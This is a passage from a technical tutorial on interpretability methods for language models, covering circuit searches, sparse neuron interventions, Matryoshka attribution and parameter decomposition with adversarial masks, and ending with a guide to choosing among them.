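A state can also hold information that the model computed much earlier. For example, the name "Mary" enters with the input vector, and the name mover heads read it in the tenth and eleventh layers. High scores at that position in the layers between would show that the name has to stay available, not that each layer processes it.

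A list of heads shows where a computation happens in more detail than a mask does, but explaining the computation still takes further experiments. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the state of each name token through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that token. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

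Circuit searches are also subject to a form of hindsight bias. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the backup heads started to copy "Mary", so the remaining preference for "Mary" understates how much the intact model relied on the regular name movers. Dropping "great" while "fun" is still in the sentence causes the same problem. To check whether their circuit was missing heads, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the two. The circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

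### From states to single neurons

Gates can also act separately on each number, or neuron, in a state. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used this approach to find which neurons control whether a language model predicts a singular or a plural verb. Their model was a recurrent network (an LSTM) with two layers of 650 neurons. For one sentence, they changed neurons at "doctors" and checked the prediction for "admire".

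Their intervention replaces selected neurons in the hidden state h:

ĥ = (1 − m) · h + m · b.

Here m = 1 means that a neuron gets a new value from the learned vector b, so the mask marks what to change, not what to keep. The optimizer minimizes

p(verb form the model preferred) / p(other form),

subject to a limit on how many neurons it may change. If the model gives "admire" a probability of 0.08 and "admires" 0.02, the ratio is 4. The intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1.

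DiffMask drops as much as possible while preserving the model's output, whereas this method makes the smallest change that flips the output. It also uses a KL penalty to limit changes to the model's other predictions. Its gates follow the Hard Concrete distribution, as in DiffMask, but it learns a single mask for the whole dataset.

In a second task, the intervention changed a pronoun referring to a person identified only by profession. The table shows how often each intervention flipped the preference when the KL penalty was used.

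| Task | Where the neurons change | Flipped | Neurons, on average | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | At the subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 |
| Verb number | At every word | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | At the subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | At every word | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 |

Changing 5 of the 1,300 neurons at a single word was enough to flip the verb in almost nine out of ten sentences. Results were similar across five language models trained from different random seeds, where changing an average of 4.7 neurons flipped the verb in 88.7% of sentences. When the search could change neurons at every word, it also found two that an earlier study had identified by testing neurons one at a time. One appeared in all 25 runs and the other in 44% of them.

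In the same setting, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% with 6 neurons, while the Hard Concrete gates took half an hour to reach 92.3% with an average of 4.3.

De Cao and colleagues conclude that a few neurons mediate verb number and play no other discernible role. The experiment gives limited support to the first part, since it shows that these neurons can control the prediction. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on them alone, because a strong signal in a few neurons could override information stored elsewhere in the model. The vector b carries the desired answer by design. In one of the neurons found earlier, for example, its average value was −1.00 for a singular verb and 0.52 for a plural one, whereas DiffMask's replacement vector should favor no answer.

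The activations after the subject suggest this happens to some extent. The changed neurons were mostly back to normal soon afterward, but the verb still flipped. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model stores the number in other neurons, or in the LSTM's separate memory cells, and that the five neurons only start the process. Replacing the same neurons with a neutral value would test whether the original prediction depends on them.

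### Matryoshka attribution

A method that flips an output finds a few places where the output can be controlled. Finding a circuit requires gates that preserve the behavior. Researchers usually want circuits of several sizes, and with an L0 penalty, each size takes a separate training run. *Matryoshka attribution*, from September 2026, instead learns one ranking of the components that works for every size.

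The method needs pairs of prompts with different correct answers. It gives every component a score, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Compute a gate for each component, sigmoid(score + c), with c chosen so that the gates add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt. Mix each component's output with its output on the second prompt, in the proportion that its gate sets.
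4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model still prefers the first prompt's answer.

Bisection finds the constant c by repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. For four components with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the gates are as follows.

| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

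Each column sums to k, so the optimizer can't leave every gate open and a sparsity penalty is unnecessary. Each row rises from left to right, so a component's value never falls as the budget grows. The circuits are nested, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

The gates in the table are far from 0 and 1, so most components are partly replaced and partly intact. DiffMask avoids intermediate gates because even a small nonzero gate can leak information. Larger differences between scores reduce the problem by pushing the gates closer to 0 and 1. With scores of 20, 10, 0 and −10 and a budget of 2, the two middle gates would be 0.993 and 0.007. The final test uses only gates of exactly 0 or 1, so a ranking that depended on leaks should do badly on it.

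The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the first step all scores are zero, so every gate equals the budget k divided by the number of components. Sampling k at random moves all the gates together between 0 and 1, which takes the model along a straight line from the second prompt's values to the first prompt's. Integrated gradients uses the same path. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are those of integrated gradients, except that they are centered and the budget distribution weights each point on the path. The scores are centered because the gates have a fixed sum, so raising one score lowers the other gates.

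After the first step, the gates differ from one another, and the model is no longer on the straight line that integrated gradients follows. Further training can therefore correct a ranking that integrated gradients would leave unchanged.

On the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the version that ranks connections scored an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%. The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and includes the Mary-and-John task.

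The benchmark divides the circuit's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by the full model's preference, then averages this ratio over circuit sizes. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The score of 5.6 is a large lead, but it means the circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so it isn't evidence that they reproduce the model well. A search can produce such circuits by dropping components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. Those heads help produce GPT-2's normal output, so a circuit without them describes the model less completely even though it scores higher.

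According to the paper, the measure has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the average. The paper therefore adds a second measure, compactness, which records how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution came first or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component. Sampling small budgets more often put it ahead but somewhat worsened its result on the first measure.

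Older mask-learning methods did worse on both measures, even when the researchers trained a separate mask for each size, which took about 50 times as much compute. The methods mostly agreed on attention heads but disagreed on MLPs, so there is more reason to doubt a circuit's MLPs than its heads. The rankings also carried over between related tasks. In Llama, the same two heads ranked high for subtraction, addition and a task about months.

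The scores still describe a dataset rather than individual examples. As future work, the paper suggests training a network to produce scores for each example, which it compares to the causal importance functions used in parameter decomposition.

### Predicting which weights an input needs

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into small pieces and predicts, for each input, which pieces the model can do without. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

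W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activations, given by the vector V_c, and writes one pattern to its output, given by U_c. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. Training determines the pieces, so they don't have to match neurons or attention heads.

A causal importance function then predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for every piece. At g = 1, the model needs the whole piece for this input. At g = 0, removing any part of the piece, or all of it, should leave the output unchanged. To test the prediction, training multiplies each piece by a mask

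m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. For g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. A piece with g = 1 always stays complete, while a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. One loss term keeps the masked model's output close to the original, and another pushes the importances toward zero.

This method applies DiffMask's per-input prediction to the weights, but a low importance is a stronger claim than a closed gate in DiffMask. DiffMask tests the output with all the dropped tokens missing. This method also requires the output to be preserved when some of the unimportant pieces are missing and others are partly present.

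In the 2025 work, each piece had its own tiny network, which predicted that piece's importance from a single number, how strongly the activations matched V_c. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They call the new method VPD.

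VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these were ever needed to a noticeable extent, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. Many of the pieces have a recognizable role. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

The pieces also give reason to doubt that the attention head is the right unit of analysis. One pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. A search that could only keep or drop whole heads would split this behavior across several heads and mix it with whatever else they do.

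The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. The decomposition's loss is 2.72 with all the pieces in place, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.99 with the importances themselves as masks. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training compute, so the 205 pieces leave out a good deal of what it learned.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that removing weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. But a removed piece in effect contributes zero to the output of its matrix, and that is still a choice. Removing a piece is safer than setting a neuron to zero because training shapes the pieces to tolerate removal.

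VPD's predictor breaks DiffMask's main rule against hindsight bias. It reads the activations from all layers and all token positions, including later ones, so the importance it assigns in the first layer can depend on what happens in the last. Its importances therefore can't show what the model had computed by a given layer. Going by the published settings, the predictor also has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it explains.

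### Guarding against masks that only look right

As a safeguard, VPD trains with both random masks and masks that a second optimizer chooses to damage the output as much as possible. This optimizer may change only the parts of pieces that the predictor has marked as unimportant. If the predictor wrongly marks a piece as unimportant, the optimizer can damage the output by changing that piece.

The adversary helps when two pieces cancel by pushing the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary mask could drop them. The adversary would remove only one, which would change the output, so VPD has to mark both as important. The smell and taste scores in the beer-rating program cancel in the same way.

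Bushnaq and colleagues show the effect with the sentence "The princess lost her crown." The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the pieces behind this prediction, first without an adversary and then with random and adversarial masks.

| Probability of "her" | 6 pieces, no adversary | 150 pieces, with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Other pieces removed as predicted | 0.895 | 1.000 |
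| Other pieces removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other pieces removed in the worst way found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six pieces also predict "her" for "The lady lost". But the prediction collapses when the adversary restores selected parts of the other pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the small set leaves out the pieces that suppress competing predictions. Using random masks in the search was not enough to prevent this failure. That search found 14 pieces, and the adversary still pushed the probability below 0.0005.

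Both sets make "her" more likely than the model does. This search rewarded predicting the correct word rather than matching the model's original probabilities, so even the set of 150 better explains what supports "her" than why the model was only 58.6% confident.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe most searches for subnetworks share the weakness of the six-piece set. Their examples make this plausible but come from a few sentences and one small model. Their own decomposition also fails against a more persistent adversary. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny, harmless effects into a large one. To limit this, the adversary in their evaluation must use the same choices for all 128 sequences in a batch. It is still unclear how much robustness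 is enough.

Using an adversary does not completely remove hindsight bias. In the counting task, the model decides whether 8, 8, 8, 1, 4 contains more 8s than 1s. If a mask marked only one 8 as important, an adversary could remove the other two and leave the 1, which would produce a tie and change the answer to "no". The mask would therefore have to protect two 8s. The answer would then stay "yes" whichever other digits the adversary removed, so the third 8 and the 1 would still count as unimportant, even though the model counted both.

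The same test would be easy to apply to DiffMask. After fitting a mask, a researcher could restore different combinations of the dropped tokens and check whether the output stays within the margin. If restoring a token changes the answer, the model's output depends on that token even though the mask dropped it.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which words are enough for this answer? | A token mask |
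| At which positions and layers does the model need stored information? | A state map |
| Which heads or connections support a behavior across a dataset? | A circuit search, such as Matryoshka attribution |
| Which neurons can switch the output to a chosen alternative? | A sparse intervention |
| Which parts of the weights does this input need? | Causal importance functions, if the model is small enough to decompose |

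A state map can also save work in a circuit search. A head in layer 6 adds its result to the state after layer 6, at its own position. If the output stays the same without that state, it doesn't depend on the head's result there, so the researcher can leave the head out of the search at that position while still considering it at others.

For the Mary-and-John task, the procedure could look like this:

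1. Compute state maps for a few hundred prompts and group the positions by role, such as "first name" or "second mention of the repeated name". Haklay and colleagues provide a way to do this for prompts of different lengths, and found that a language model can define and assign the roles.
2. Keep every combination of role and layer that has a high score in more than a small share of the prompts. An average over all prompts could hide a mechanism that only some of them use.
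3. Search for heads or connections only at those places.
4. Replace everything outside the search area at once, and check that the model's output hardly changes.

The example prompt has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 2,016 combinations of head and position. In a made-up case where the maps left five positions with six layers each, 360 combinations would remain. The reduction would be larger for long prompts, where most positions may be irrelevant.

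The two stages should use the same replacement values. If the circuit search takes its values from prompts with other names, the state map should too. Otherwise, the map may keep states only because they contain grammatical information, which the circuit search never removes.

The fourth step is necessary because De Cao and colleagues trained a separate state mask for each layer. Even if the model can do without the dropped states at any one layer, its output may change when they are dropped at every layer at once. If the output changes in this step, the researcher should lower the cutoff for the scores and search a larger area.
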